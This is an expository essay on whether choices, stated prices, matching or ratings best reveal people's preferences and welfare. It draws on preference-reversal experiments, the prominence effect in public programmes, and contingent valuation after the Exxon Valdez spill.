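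The fourth step, that choices can settle any question economists care about, holds up somewhat better. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, take it as a fair test for anyone who wants to use other data, and try to pass it. Their example is a shopper who looks through the options one at a time, stops, and takes the best one she has seen. If she picks x from one shelf and y from another, and both shelves hold both, her tastes may have changed, or she may not have noticed x the second time. Caplin and Dean show that any set of ordinary choices fits this account, so ordinary choices can't test it.

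They propose to record how a choice develops. A person looks through a set of lotteries, clicks on the one she currently likes best, and may change her selection as often as she wants. The experimenter counts as her choice whichever lottery is highlighted at a random moment that she doesn't know in advance, so she has a reason to keep her current favourite highlighted. If she moves from y to x, she must have seen y, and so she prefers x to y. This makes the account of searching testable, because it fails if the inferred preferences form a cycle.

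Gul and Pesendorfer might reply that the clicks are also choices, made with money at stake, and that an economist could learn the same thing by rearranging the shelf and seeing whether the shopper now takes x. I think this reply is mostly right.

It does concede that an economist has to know which choices to collect. Caplin and Dean make the more modest claim that other data help to narrow down a very large number of possible models.

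In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List object to the opening premise, that the models are only about choices. They call this behaviourism, the view that preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing behaviour. Psychologists and linguists largely gave it up after Noam Chomsky's attack on B. F. Skinner in 1959. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states that scientists can't observe directly, just as physicists once couldn't observe much of what they studied. They argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists have pots and pans for evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Even if choices were the only evidence available to economists, their theories could still be about what people want and believe.

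Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to reduce decisions to brain processes, but they think this is a separate issue, since one can believe in minds without explaining everything by neurons. Their argument shows that scientific method doesn't require economists to restrict themselves to choices, but not that economists have to be interested in anything else. Camerer says that the part of the case about what economists should be interested in is simply a definition of economics, and that nobody can debate a definition. But a definition of economics doesn't determine what a health agency, or anyone else who isn't doing economics in that sense, should accept as evidence of what people want.

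### Defining welfare by choice

Schipper criticizes the definition of welfare with a thought experiment. A black box chooses x over y, so by the definition, whatever is inside is better off with x. Then someone reveals that the box contains a machine. Most economists would say they had been tricked, because they attribute welfare to people and not to machines. Choices can't reveal whether the box contains a person or a machine, since for any finite list of a person's choices, an engineer could build a machine that looks up the same answers. Schipper concludes that standard economics has content that no choice procedure can reveal.

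Gul and Pesendorfer could say that economists decide whom to study before they start, and that this decision is not part of the theory. That would defend their account of testing, but not the definition of welfare as choice. Under that definition, anything that chooses has welfare, and anyone who wants to exclude the machine needs a reason that has nothing to do with its choices.

Schipper also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every possible machine, whether its choices satisfy a given list of axioms. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The difficulty comes entirely from machines that might never answer. If someone answers every question and the number of options is finite, an economist could offer every set of options and check the choices against the axioms.

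The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that a choice depends on what a person believes as well as on what she wants. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look left before stepping into the road, but stepping into the road doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Caplin (2016), in *Economic Data Engineering*, describes a less obvious case, in which investors behave differently after a loss. An economist who saw only their trades might conclude that they hate losses, but an experiment that measured their beliefs found that losses had made them more pessimistic about the future.

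Gul and Pesendorfer have a partial answer, because choices can reveal beliefs too. If the visitor can choose between a bet that pays $10 if the next car comes from the left and one that pays $10 if it comes from the right, his choice shows which he expects. The objection therefore doesn't prove that beliefs can't be inferred from a person's choices taken together, but it does refute the simple reading of the definition, on which whatever someone picks is better for her. If the definition instead refers to what she would pick if she were properly informed, somebody has to decide what counts as properly informed.

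Amartya Sen had raised a more basic problem in the 1970s. People sometimes act on what he called commitment, choosing something they believe will leave them worse off than an available alternative. Two prisoners who refuse to betray each other behave as if each cared about the other's sentence. They may in fact care, or each may care only about his own sentence and follow a rule of loyalty. An observer can't tell which from their silence. In Sen's later example about manners, a dinner guest takes an apple when two are left in the bowl but takes nothing when only one is left, even though she still wants it.

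Economists can accommodate the apple by letting preferences depend on what else is on offer, as Gul and Pesendorfer's own model of temptation does. This lets them describe the choices, but it makes the definition of welfare harder to defend. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, illustrates the problem with a man who can split a sum of money equally with a partner or keep all of it. His well-being is his enjoyment of the outcome, minus his guilt whenever he passes over the more virtuous option. Suppose keeping everything gives him 10 units of enjoyment and 100 units of guilt, while splitting gives him 5 units of enjoyment and no guilt. His well-being would be −90 if he kept everything and 5 if he split, so he splits. If someone else had handed him all the money, he would have felt no guilt and his well-being would have been 10.

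If the enjoyment is reversed, so that splitting gives him 10 and keeping everything gives him 5, he compares −95 with 10 and splits again, but now he would be worse off if somebody handed him all the money. His choices are the same in both versions, whatever set of options he faces, so nobody can tell from them which outcome would suit him better if he weren't the one choosing. Asking him whether he would like someone else to impose the selfish outcome doesn't help, because saying yes would make him responsible for it.

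The man's choices are perfectly consistent, so the problem isn't limited to anomalies like preference reversals. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) conclude that no analysis of welfare rests only on choices, because every one also needs an assumption about how choices relate to well-being. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) acknowledge that this assumption is often harmless.

Gul and Pesendorfer can consistently keep their definition by denying that there is any further fact about the man's well-being. But then saying that someone is better off with x means only that they would choose x, which by itself gives nobody a reason to provide it.

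### Other reasons for favouring choice

At least three other reasons to give choice special weight do not depend on the definition. One is the argument from incentives, that a choice has consequences for the person who makes it. This argument treats a choice as good evidence of something else, so it holds even though the definition fails. But it supports selling prices as much as choices between bets when both involve real money.

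Another argument for giving choice priority is that choices resemble the behaviour economists usually want to predict. This argument also still holds, but it is weaker when they want to predict what price someone will name.

The third is that people have authority over their own lives, and others should respect their decisions whether or not the decisions are good for them. The objections above don't apply to this, because it is a moral claim rather than a claim about measurement. A choice may reflect guilt or a commitment, as long as it is the person's own. Bernheim lists this among the grounds for deferring to choice, alongside the claim that choices are good proxies for well-being. He also mentions governance, since a general policy of deferring to people's choices may serve them better than letting officials overrule them.

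A person's authority over her own life gives less support to choice over other responses than it may seem to. It is a reason for a doctor or a government to put her decision ahead of their own opinion of what is good for her, but not obviously a reason to put what she picks ahead of what she says. Someone who asks a friend not to let him order another drink, and then orders one, exercises this authority both times. Likewise, a person who favors one bet when choosing and another when pricing them has made both decisions herself.

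### When choices conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel make no claim about people's underlying objectives. They treat choices as the right guide to welfare because they are choices, and ask what follows when those choices conflict.

They describe each decision by a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what someone picks, but that another person deciding for her should not treat as part of what she gets, such as when she decides, the order of a list, or which option is the default. To decide whether a feature belongs in d, they suggest asking whether it would change if someone else made the decision for her. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option, while the fact that she chose at noon would change, so it belongs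 to the condition.

Let C(X, d) be the options that she is willing to choose from X under condition d, and let G be the collection of situations that an analyst takes as a guide to her welfare. Bernheim and Rangel then define a relation P*:

x P* y if, for every (X, d) in G in which both x and y are available, y is not in C(X, d).

x ranks above y only if a person never chooses y when she could have x. If her choices never conflict, this is the same as the ordinary revealed-preference ranking. If she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, neither ranks above the other, and the analyst has to accept that.

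The relation can't contain a cycle, whatever her choices are like, provided that G includes at least one situation for every finite set of options and that she always picks something. Suppose that a ranked above b, b above c, and c above a. If she were offered all three, she couldn't pick b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. She would have to pick nothing, which contradicts the assumption. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* draws more distinctions than any other relation that never ranks another option in a set above one she picked from it.

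### The two bets under this rule

The woman with the two bets chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but prices the likely bet at $7 and the long shot at $20. Suppose that, like most people who reversed in the test with the sure sum, she also prefers $9 in cash to either bet when she chooses directly. Applying the rule requires reading her prices as choices under another condition. By pricing the long shot at $20, she commits to keeping it if the offer turns out to be $9, and by pricing the likely bet at $7, she commits to selling it at that offer. Tversky and colleagues also ran a version in which people might play whichever bet they had priced higher, so setting the two prices amounted to choosing between the bets.

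| Options | When she chooses directly | When she names prices |
|---|---|---|
| Likely bet or long shot | Likely bet | Long shot |
| Long shot or $9 | $9 | Long shot |
| Likely bet or $9 | $9 | $9 |

The two conditions agree only in the last row, so $9 ranks above the likely bet and no other pair is ranked. Someone who had to give her one of the three could rule out only the likely bet, which she chose over the other bet when she saw the two side by side.

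The ambiguity disappears if the analyst removes one of the conditions from G. Without the prices, the order is $9, then the likely bet, then the long shot. Without the direct choices, it is the long shot, then $9, then the likely bet. The order therefore depends on which condition the analyst removes, and her choices can't settle that, because the conflict is among those choices.

How much this matters depends on how much the results differ between conditions. For the man who gave money more weight when pricing than when choosing, any sum between about $3.00 and $4.96 is neither better nor worse than the long shot, while for the likely bet only a five-cent range is unclear. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their ranking approaches the standard one as the inconsistencies shrink.

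Asking the woman which of her answers she wants to stand by doesn't settle which one should count. Her reply is another choice, made under a further condition, and we can't derive its priority over the others from her choices alone. Asking her to choose between that reply and her earlier answers raises the same problem again. The students who changed an answer after Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter argued with them had also made another choice in this sense.

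Bernheim and Rangel think an analyst needs a reason to exclude choices made under a particular condition, and they find a failure to take in information the most convincing one. If someone picks x when he hears the options described and y when part of the description is in writing, and the room turns out to have been too dark to read in, his choice of x is the better guide. To identify such failures, Bernheim and Rangel explicitly allow evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or a test of what the person understood. They call this a mild modification because the evidence only determines which choices count and never replaces them. But it gives up the claim that only choices bear on welfare.

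This criterion doesn't clearly exclude either condition for the bets. Someone who names $20 may not realise that she is turning down $9. An experimenter could ask her, and if she didn't realise it, that would be a good reason to disregard her price. Otherwise the evidence counts against both measures, since people may neglect the odds when they set prices but seem to neglect the prizes when they choose.

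Bernheim and Rangel's other possible criteria don't settle the matter. Favouring simple decisions would support a direct choice between two bets, but Bernheim and Rangel show that a ranking built only on choices between pairs can be circular. Favouring conditions under which people are consistent would support stated prices, since any set of prices puts the options in order. Favouring the most common condition depends on how the conditions are counted. People choose between goods at fixed prices every day and rarely name a price, so counting shopping trips would support choice, but it isn't obvious why that should decide what a bet is worth to someone.

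### Poor choices and mistaken ones

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They name five things that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and decisions that trade off the present against the future. Someone who stays with the default contribution to a pension plan because she never filled in the form has made a choice in the economist's sense, but that choice is weak evidence of how much she wants to save.

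Beshears and colleagues suggest several ways of getting closer to what people want. An employer can require workers to make an active decision, so that nobody ends up with a default through inertia. An analyst can look at what people choose once they are experienced or well informed. If people with the same tastes make random errors, their combined behaviour may show what they want better than any one person's. Analysts can also use a formal model to separate errors from tastes, or ask people what they prefer. In a passage that appears in Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008), they write that self-reports should have "some standing".

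Experience is the most relevant of these for the bets, because limited experience is one of the five warning signs and hardly anyone has sold long shots before. Grether and Cox tested this with repeated auctions. The bids moved towards the choices, but only in a market, and perhaps partly because people copied each other. Averaging doesn't help, because the errors in the bets, if they are errors, run mostly in one direction. Combining many people's prices only gives a more precise estimate of an inflated price.

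Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015) dispute the idea that a person has normative preferences underneath her mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they criticise economists who treat every departure from the theory of rational choice as an error and then try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without it. They argue that this assumes an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences are somehow blocked by ordinary psychology, and that nobody has given grounds for believing in such an agent. The results on bets give their objection some support. Collins and James found that people's attitudes to risk under one procedure were uncorrelated with their attitudes under another, which one would not expect if errors were hiding a single stable attitude.

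If Infante and colleagues are right, an analyst can't justify overruling either the woman's price or her choice by saying that it misrepresents what she really wants. Another article with the same title as Bernheim's, *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, is more practical. Its working presumption is that governments should respect what people choose, but welfare grounds can override this, for example when people die early or fall seriously ill and get too little in return. That position needs some account of what makes a life go well, which the proposal to count only choices was meant to avoid.

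## Public programmes: choosing and matching give different trade-offs

A ministry that wants its road safety spending to reflect what the public wants can describe two programmes and ask people which they favour, or ask what one programme would have to cost to be as good as the other. In the experiments on bets, the prices seemed less reliable than the choices because people often didn't act on the prices they named, but with public programmes there is more reason to doubt the choices.

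### Choosing between options that are equally good

If someone says that two options are equally good, most theories of choice imply that she will pick each about half the time. Slovic (1974) tested this in four experiments in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, and published them in a journal in 1975.

In one of them, 41 male students at the University of Michigan saw two baseball players, each described by batting average and home runs. One of the four numbers was missing, and the students filled in the value that would make the players equally valuable to their teams. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, they ranked four players, including the two they had equated. Slovic had found in a pilot survey that 12 of 14 people thought batting average mattered more than home runs. If the students had ranked the equated players at random, about 10 would have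 put the player with the higher batting average ahead both times. Instead, 22 did, while 6 put the player with more home runs ahead both times.

Another 101 students, at the University of Oregon, adjusted pairs of options of ten kinds so that the two in each pair were equally attractive, and then chose between them. One gift package, for example, contained $10 in cash and a coupon book worth $32, and the other contained more cash and fewer coupons. In 78% of the choices, students took the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important. The figure ranged from 64% for athletes, compared on chin-ups and sit-ups, to 88% for the gifts. The students rated the importance of the attributes a week after their first choices, so some may have called an attribute important because they had already chosen by it. For baseball players, the ratings came from other people, so this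 can't explain that result.

Critics of matching had argued that filling in a missing number is an unnatural task that people do carelessly. So Slovic had 14 smokers identify combinations of money and cigarettes they found equally good by accepting or rejecting offers of real money and cigarettes. He dropped five smokers because their answers depended heavily on which combination he had used as the starting point. Of the other nine, five clearly favoured the option with more money, one favoured cigarettes, one had a favourite combination, and two showed no consistent preference.

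Finally, Slovic skipped the matching. He told 11 colleagues at his research institute that one typist was faster and another did neater work, and that in their own judgment the two advantages cancelled out exactly. Ten of the 11 picked the neater typist. One explained that other people would see the quality of the work but not how quickly it was done. In follow-up interviews with six more employees, Slovic corrected anyone who denied that the typists were equal. Five still picked the neater one, and the sixth suggested tossing a coin.

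If two options really are equal, a person loses nothing by always taking the one that is better in the more important respect, so this pattern is not irrational. It counts against choice as a measure of preference only if people also do this when the options are unequal, and so reject something they would otherwise value more. Slovic suspected that they did, but acknowledged that this went beyond his data. He pointed to "Zero Defects", a programme that more than 12,000 firms adopted to eliminate faulty work. Quality is an easy goal to defend, but many of the firms found that as quality rose they produced less and missed deadlines, and a high percentage abandoned the programme.

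### Lives against money

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two programmes for reducing road deaths in Israel, where traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year. Some participants chose between the programmes. Others saw the same description with one of its four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive.

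| | Deaths per year | Yearly cost | Share choosing it | Share who would choose it, judging by their matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million | 67% | 4% |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million | 33% | 96% |

A matching answer implies a choice. Suppose that the cost of X is missing and a woman writes $47 million. If X at $47 million is as good as Y, then X at its actual cost of $55 million is worse, so she ought to choose Y. The same reasoning works for the other missing numbers. If the deaths under Y are missing and she writes 590, then Y is better than X at its actual 570 deaths, so she ought to choose Y.

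These answers also imply a value for preventing a death. Programme X prevents 70 more deaths than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional life saved. People should favour X if they would spend more than that to save a life, and Y if they would spend less. The woman who wrote $47 million would pay $35 million more to save 70 lives, or $500,000 each. Most people who chose between the programmes behaved as if a life was worth more than $614,000, while nearly all of those who matched them behaved as if it was worth less.

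Different people answered the two questions, so the experiment doesn't show that any one person was inconsistent. But a gap of 63 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance differences between the groups. According to Slovic, the gap ran in the same direction in every problem the researchers tried. This is the prominence effect, in which the more important, or prominent, attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching. The researchers suspected the same effect in choices between bets.

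The people who matched the programmes valued one much more than the other, so the result can't be explained as harmless tie-breaking. It also doesn't come from a difference in how the options were shown, since both groups saw the two programmes together.

### Why choice favours the prominent attribute

Slovic's explanation was that people want a reason for what they choose. "It saves more lives" is easier to understand and harder to criticise than "it saves fewer lives, but at an acceptable rate per dollar". Filling in a missing number doesn't require taking a side in the same way. The colleagues who picked the neater typist gave reasons of this kind, although they didn't know beforehand that he would ask for any. If the need for justification influenced them, they were partly justifying the choice to themselves.

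Another explanation is that choosing and matching call for different kinds of thinking. A person who is choosing only has to decide which option is better, and can do that by taking the one that is ahead on the most important attribute. Matching requires a quantity, so the person has to consider how much of one attribute is worth how much of the other. Psychologists call this strategy compatibility, because the way of thinking fits the form of the answer.

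In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) compared ways of measuring preferences between options described by two attributes, such as price and quality. People favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one option to the other, less often when they rated the options, and least often when they matched them or put a money value on them. This is expected if the prominence effect depends on how much quantitative thinking a question demands, since a rating requires a number but doesn't force anyone to state a trade-off. The need to justify an answer is harder to accept as the only explanation, because it isn't obvious why a rating should need less defending than a choice and more than a price.

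A third possible explanation, scale compatibility, helped to explain the high prices of long shots but seems to explain little here. It would mean that people who filled in a cost gave too much weight to money because they were answering in money. But people who filled in a number of deaths should then have given extra weight to lives, and only 4% of all the matching answers favoured X, so any such effect was probably small. Fischer and Hawkins also concluded that, when no risk is involved, the prominence effect is much stronger than scale compatibility.

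These explanations differ on which method misleads. If people choose X because it is easier to defend, their choice partly reflects what they think sounds respectable. If they choose it because they skipped the arithmetic, their choice reflects which consideration they rank higher but not the amounts involved. However, someone might sincerely believe that a ministry shouldn't turn down a chance to save 70 people because of the cost, and discover this only when faced with the decision. In that case the matching question is misleading, because answering it requires an exchange rate they don't accept.

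### Experts and medical treatments

In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (2022), Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues repeated Slovic's design with 1,217 Swedish adults and with members of an international society for people who work on health-care priorities. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients needed treatment. One treatment killed 1% of them immediately and cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. Later in the survey, they chose between the two treatments, with the second at the cost they had given. A second scenario involved a spinal operation that paralysed 2% of patients.

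| | Chose the safer cancer treatment | Chose the safer spinal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish adults | 90% | 94% |
| Experts | 81% | 86% |

Someone who wrote 1.2 million kronor for the safer cancer treatment accepted spending an extra 200 million kronor on 1,000 patients to prevent 10 deaths. A health service could spend that money on other patients, and Persson and colleagues think choosing makes this cost easy to miss because the question doesn't include those patients. Experts, who deal with such trade-offs at work, favoured the safer treatment a little less often than the public, but still more than four times out of five.

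But participants chose only between options they had called equal, so they may only have been breaking ties, like Slovic's baseball fans. Persson and colleagues say their results show how many people lean towards safety, but not how strongly. They also note that the safer treatment carried no risk at all, which may be a stronger reason to choose it than a reduction from 2% to 1% would be.

The study also raises a problem for matching. Persson and colleagues excluded participants who gave the safer treatment a cost no higher than that of the riskier one, since that implies that avoiding the deaths is worth nothing. This removed 557 of the 1,217 adults from the cancer scenario and 373 from the spinal one. The researchers think most of these answers were protests against putting a price on health. Whatever the reason, nearly half of the public sample didn't give a usable answer to the matching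 question about cancer, whereas people can at least answer a choice question.

### When the other options on the list matter

Choices also shift with the other options on offer and with the wording of the question, even when neither should matter. Researchers ran 22 studies for *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* to see whether the prices people are willing to pay shift as much. They made three kinds of change:

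- They added a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others. One restaurant had four stars and was 5 minutes away, and another had five stars and was 25 minutes away. The decoy had five stars but was 45 minutes away, which made the second restaurant look better.
- They asked people which of two lottery tickets they wanted to get, or which of two they already had they would give up. For prices, they asked how much people would pay for each ticket or accept for it.
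- They moved both options into the future. People could have two macarons now or three in a week, or else two in 51 weeks or three in 52.

The table shows the share of people who favoured the second restaurant, the better lottery ticket, the three macarons or the apartment farther from work, before and after the change. That apartment was either more recently renovated or closer to a supermarket than the other.

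| Change | When choosing | When naming prices |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a decoy restaurant | 30% → 52% | 91% → 92% |
| Giving up a lottery ticket instead of getting one | 93% → 58% | 93% → 90% |
| Moving both deliveries of macarons into the future | 43% → 88% | 76% → 88% |
| Adding a decoy apartment (renovation and commute) | 19% → 43% | 44% → 39% |
| Adding a decoy apartment (supermarket and commute) | 49% → 65% | 48% → 57% |

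The lottery result, which involved real money, is a problem for choice as a measure of preference. One ticket gave an 80% chance of $1.50 and a 20% chance of losing 10 cents, and the other gave a 50% chance of 50 cents. On average they were worth $1.18 and 25 cents, yet 42% of the people who had to give one up gave up the better one. Some may have misread the question and clicked on the ticket they wanted to keep. The psychologist Eldar Shafir, who devised the original version, suggested that people favour options with striking good and bad features when choosing what to take, but keep the moderate ones when choosing what to give up. That fits Slovic's idea that people choose by looking for reasons, since the $1.50 is a reason to take the better ticket and the possible loss is a reason to give it up.

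Stated prices look steadier than choices partly because 91% of people already put the higher price on one restaurant, so a decoy couldn't raise that share much. The apartments with different renovation dates are a fairer test because people were almost evenly split on which one they priced higher. There, the decoy still changed choices but not prices.

The researchers' explanation is that a person naming a price thinks of what similar things cost, while a person choosing compares the options in front of her. When neither attribute had much to do with market prices, as with the distances to work and to a supermarket, the decoy affected prices about as much as choices. In another study, the researchers told British participants that rents in an American city averaged either $1.50 or $3.00 per square foot. The median rent that people would pay for a 475-square-foot apartment was $712.50 in the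 first case and $1,425 in the second, exactly 475 times the average rent per square foot. So at least in the middle of the range, people seem to have worked out what the apartment would cost rather than how much they wanted it.

So stated prices are steady because of the market, and they probably wouldn't be for programmes that prevent deaths or protect wetlands, which have no market price.

### Side by side or one at a time

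Seeing options one at a time instead of side by side can reverse a preference even when the form of the answer stays the same. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one ($27 against $19), but people who saw only one would pay more for the intact one ($24 against $20). Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but it is easy to see that a torn cover is bad.

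In the experiments in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004), people who considered bets separately favoured the riskier ones, while people who considered them in pairs favoured the safer ones. This held whether they were choosing a bet to play or setting a selling price, so the usual reversal between choosing and pricing disappeared once the presentation was the same.

Other results show that presentation is not the whole explanation. The students who rated delayed payments one at a time, for instance, mostly gave ratings that agreed with the choices they had made between pairs. In one of the lottery studies, people saw both tickets and said which they would pay more to get, or charge more to give up. The share favouring the better ticket was similar in both cases (83% and 90%), but in direct choices it fell from 88% when getting a ticket to 45% when giving one up. The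 people who matched the road programmes also saw both at once.

Seeing options side by side therefore accounts for almost none to nearly all of the gap between choices and one-at-a-time answers, depending on the options. It should matter most when an important attribute is hard to judge on its own. "Prevents 70 deaths" may be hard to judge this way, since most people have no idea how many deaths a good road programme prevents.

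Neither presentation is clearly the right one. Comparing the dictionaries helps people notice the number of entries, but someone who buys the shorter one will use it without the other beside it and may never miss the extra entries.

### Why there may be no neutral question

These results support the claim that no response mode is canonical, meaning that none should take priority as the measure of what people prefer. Each mode leads people to weight the attributes differently. To say that one mode distorts their preferences, a researcher needs to know the undistorted weights, but she can only find them by asking people, which itself requires a response mode.

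Some simple algebra shows the difficulty. Let *k* be the amount that a person would truly spend to prevent a death, and suppose that each response mode adds some bias to it:

choice: *k* + *b*₁

matching: *k* + *b*₂

rating: *k* + *b*₃

A researcher can observe the three totals, but there are four unknowns. Adding another response mode provides another total but also another unknown bias, so there is always one more unknown than there are totals. From the data alone, she can work out only the differences between the biases. She can solve for *k* by assuming that the bias in choice is zero, as many economists in effect do, but she could equally well assume that the bias in matching is zero.

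Thermometers can be checked against something known independently, such as melting ice. The closest equivalent for preferences is a pair of options in which one is better in every respect. If a response mode ranks the worse option higher, that ranking is wrong whatever the person's values are. The matching answers of hundreds of Persson's participants fail this test. But the test can't show how much a life is worth, because any positive value of *k* passes it.

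The psychologist David Krantz went further and suggested that there may be no *k* to find, because people have many goals that they can't reduce to one scale. He also suggested that people do and should act as problem solvers instead of maximising a single quantity. On that view, the algebra wrongly assumes that a fixed value lies behind the biased answers.

### Better and worse for a purpose

A defender of choice can accept all this and reply that a response mode only has to be good enough for some purpose. If a minister wants to know which programme would win a referendum, she should ask people to choose, because voting is a choice and the prominence effect will influence it too. Slovic predicted in 1974, for example, that a government torn between one alliance that is better for defence and another that is better for trade will pick defence with a probability of perhaps 0.7 or 0.8.

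If a ministry has to divide a fixed budget among many programmes, always picking the one with fewer deaths in each pair would lead to more deaths overall, even though saving lives is the choosers' main concern. Programme X saves 100 lives for $55 million, and programme Y saves 30 lives for $12 million. If the ministry could find four programmes like Y, they would save 120 lives for $48 million. This argument depends on the ministry spending the savings on other ways to save lives, however, and nobody told the participants that it would. Participants who expected the savings to go into the general budget had a sensible reason to choose X.

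We can also compare response modes by how much decoys affect them. A person's view of two restaurants shouldn't depend on whether a third, worse one is on the list. If adding it changes their response, the response has been distorted, and we can tell this without knowing their true preference. Decoys distort choices more than other responses when market prices can keep those responses stable, and about as much when they can't. But a measure can pass this test and still be inaccurate, as the $712.50 rent illustrates.

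Experience may also reduce distortion. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) studied how people form preferences about something new by having 84 students listen to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Some students only read descriptions, some heard the noises, and others chose between pairs, with either an obvious best option or a real trade-off. Preferences became stable fastest among those who faced real trade-offs. In later studies, both making a choice and choosing repeatedly increased stability.

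This is good evidence that some conditions produce more settled answers than others, but it doesn't show that choice and matching would settle on the same trade-off. Someone who practised choosing between road programmes might become very consistent in picking the one that saves more lives, and someone who practised matching might become just as consistent in giving a lower value per life.

### Rules for asking well

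If people construct preferences while they answer, they may do so well or badly. Slovic reports that he, Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein wrote in 1993 that people who design surveys of public values should see themselves as architects building a defensible statement of value, not as archaeologists uncovering one. The three recommended a technique from decision analysis in which the designer splits a complicated option into its attributes, asks people about each, and combines the answers.

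John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade extended the metaphor in 1999 by proposing a "building code" for preferences. An inspector can check whether builders did the work properly, even with no original to compare the new house with. Similarly, a researcher can check whether people understood what was on offer, considered all the main attributes and thought about the trade-offs, and whether their answers stay consistent when she asks in a different way.

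The code accepts the claim that no response mode is canonical, but shifts attention from the answer to the process that led to it. This makes it possible to reject some answers, such as when someone values the safer cancer treatment at less than the dangerous one because he misread the question. A quick choice based on a single attribute would also do badly by this standard.

But a rule that people should think through the trade-offs favours the quantitative thinking that matching encourages, so it will tend to lower the value people put on the prominent attribute. Someone who has concluded after careful thought that money shouldn't count against a life could object that the rule treats her view as careless. Slovic allows for such views, writing that different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have derived them thoughtfully.

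Persson and colleagues suggest a question that would help separate the two cases. After someone picks the safer treatment at the cost she had said made the two treatments equally good, the researcher can keep raising that cost until she switches. If she switches after a small increase, her choice did little more than break a tie, and her two answers nearly agree. If she switches only once the cost has doubled, she puts a much higher value on safety when choosing than when matching, and the researcher can show her both figures and ask her to reconsider. If no cost would make her switch, she isn't trading health for money at all, and reporting any number as her price would be a mistake.

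## Environmental harm and jury awards: votes, dollar amounts and ratings

Courts sometimes have to set a dollar value on something nobody buys or sells, such as a coast free of oil or the wrong a careless manufacturer did to a customer. Stated prices already looked unreliable for bets, where people overprice long shots, but an experimenter can at least compare a bet's price with its average payoff. There is no such benchmark for a coast or a wrong. In the 1990s, economists advising the US government and psychologists studying juries both concluded that asking ordinary people to name an amount was a bad method. The economists recommended asking for a choice instead, and the psychologists recommended asking for a rating.

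### The oil spill panel

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil along the coast. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing the damage from spills. Some damage is easy to price. If a spill kills fish, the fishermen's loss is the lost catch multiplied by its market price. But many people who will never go to Alaska would still be sorry to see its coast ruined, and economists call what the coast is worth to them its passive-use value. These people don't travel there or buy anything connected with it, so economists have no choices from which to measure that value.

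The one available method was contingent valuation, a survey in which people are told about a programme, such as measures to prevent a spill, and asked what they would pay for it. NOAA asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates in economics Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the results were reliable enough to use. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993), Arrow, Solow and colleagues took several objections seriously. In one study, people would pay as much on average to stop 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. People may reasonably pay less for each additional bird, but it is hard to see why they would pay a fair sum for the first 2,000 and nothing for the next 198,000. Defenders of the method replied that respondents had been told that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 were "about 2%", so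 both numbers may have sounded negligible. The panel still thought the result raised serious questions.

Surveys also ask about one programme at a time. A household that says it would pay $50 to prevent one spill probably wouldn't pay $50 to prevent each other kind of environmental damage, since the total could exceed its income. Small exaggerations matter because researchers multiply the average answer by the number of households. With 100 million households, an average of $20 comes to $2 billion.

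People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually pay. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked another group to give it. More people agreed when the gift was hypothetical, but those who agreed offered about the same amounts in both groups.

### Why the panel preferred a vote

The panel had two objections to the open-ended question, "What is the most you would pay?" People almost never have to put a dollar value on a public good, so trivial features of the survey are likely to influence their answers. And anyone who takes the question seriously may notice that they can make a point by writing a large figure without having to pay it.

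The panel recommended telling people what the programme would cost them and asking them to vote for or against it, as in a referendum. Americans are used to voting on things like school bonds. The panel also saw no strategic reason for people to vote dishonestly, since a person who wouldn't pay $30 gains nothing by voting for a programme that costs her $30.

A vote shows only whether someone values the programme at more or less than its cost, so researchers quote different costs to different random groups. If 70% vote for a programme at $10, 50% at $30 and 20% at $100, the median value is $30. This method needs many respondents because splitting a sample into groups makes each percentage less precise. The panel calculated that a simple random sample of 1,000 people measures a single percentage to within about three points.

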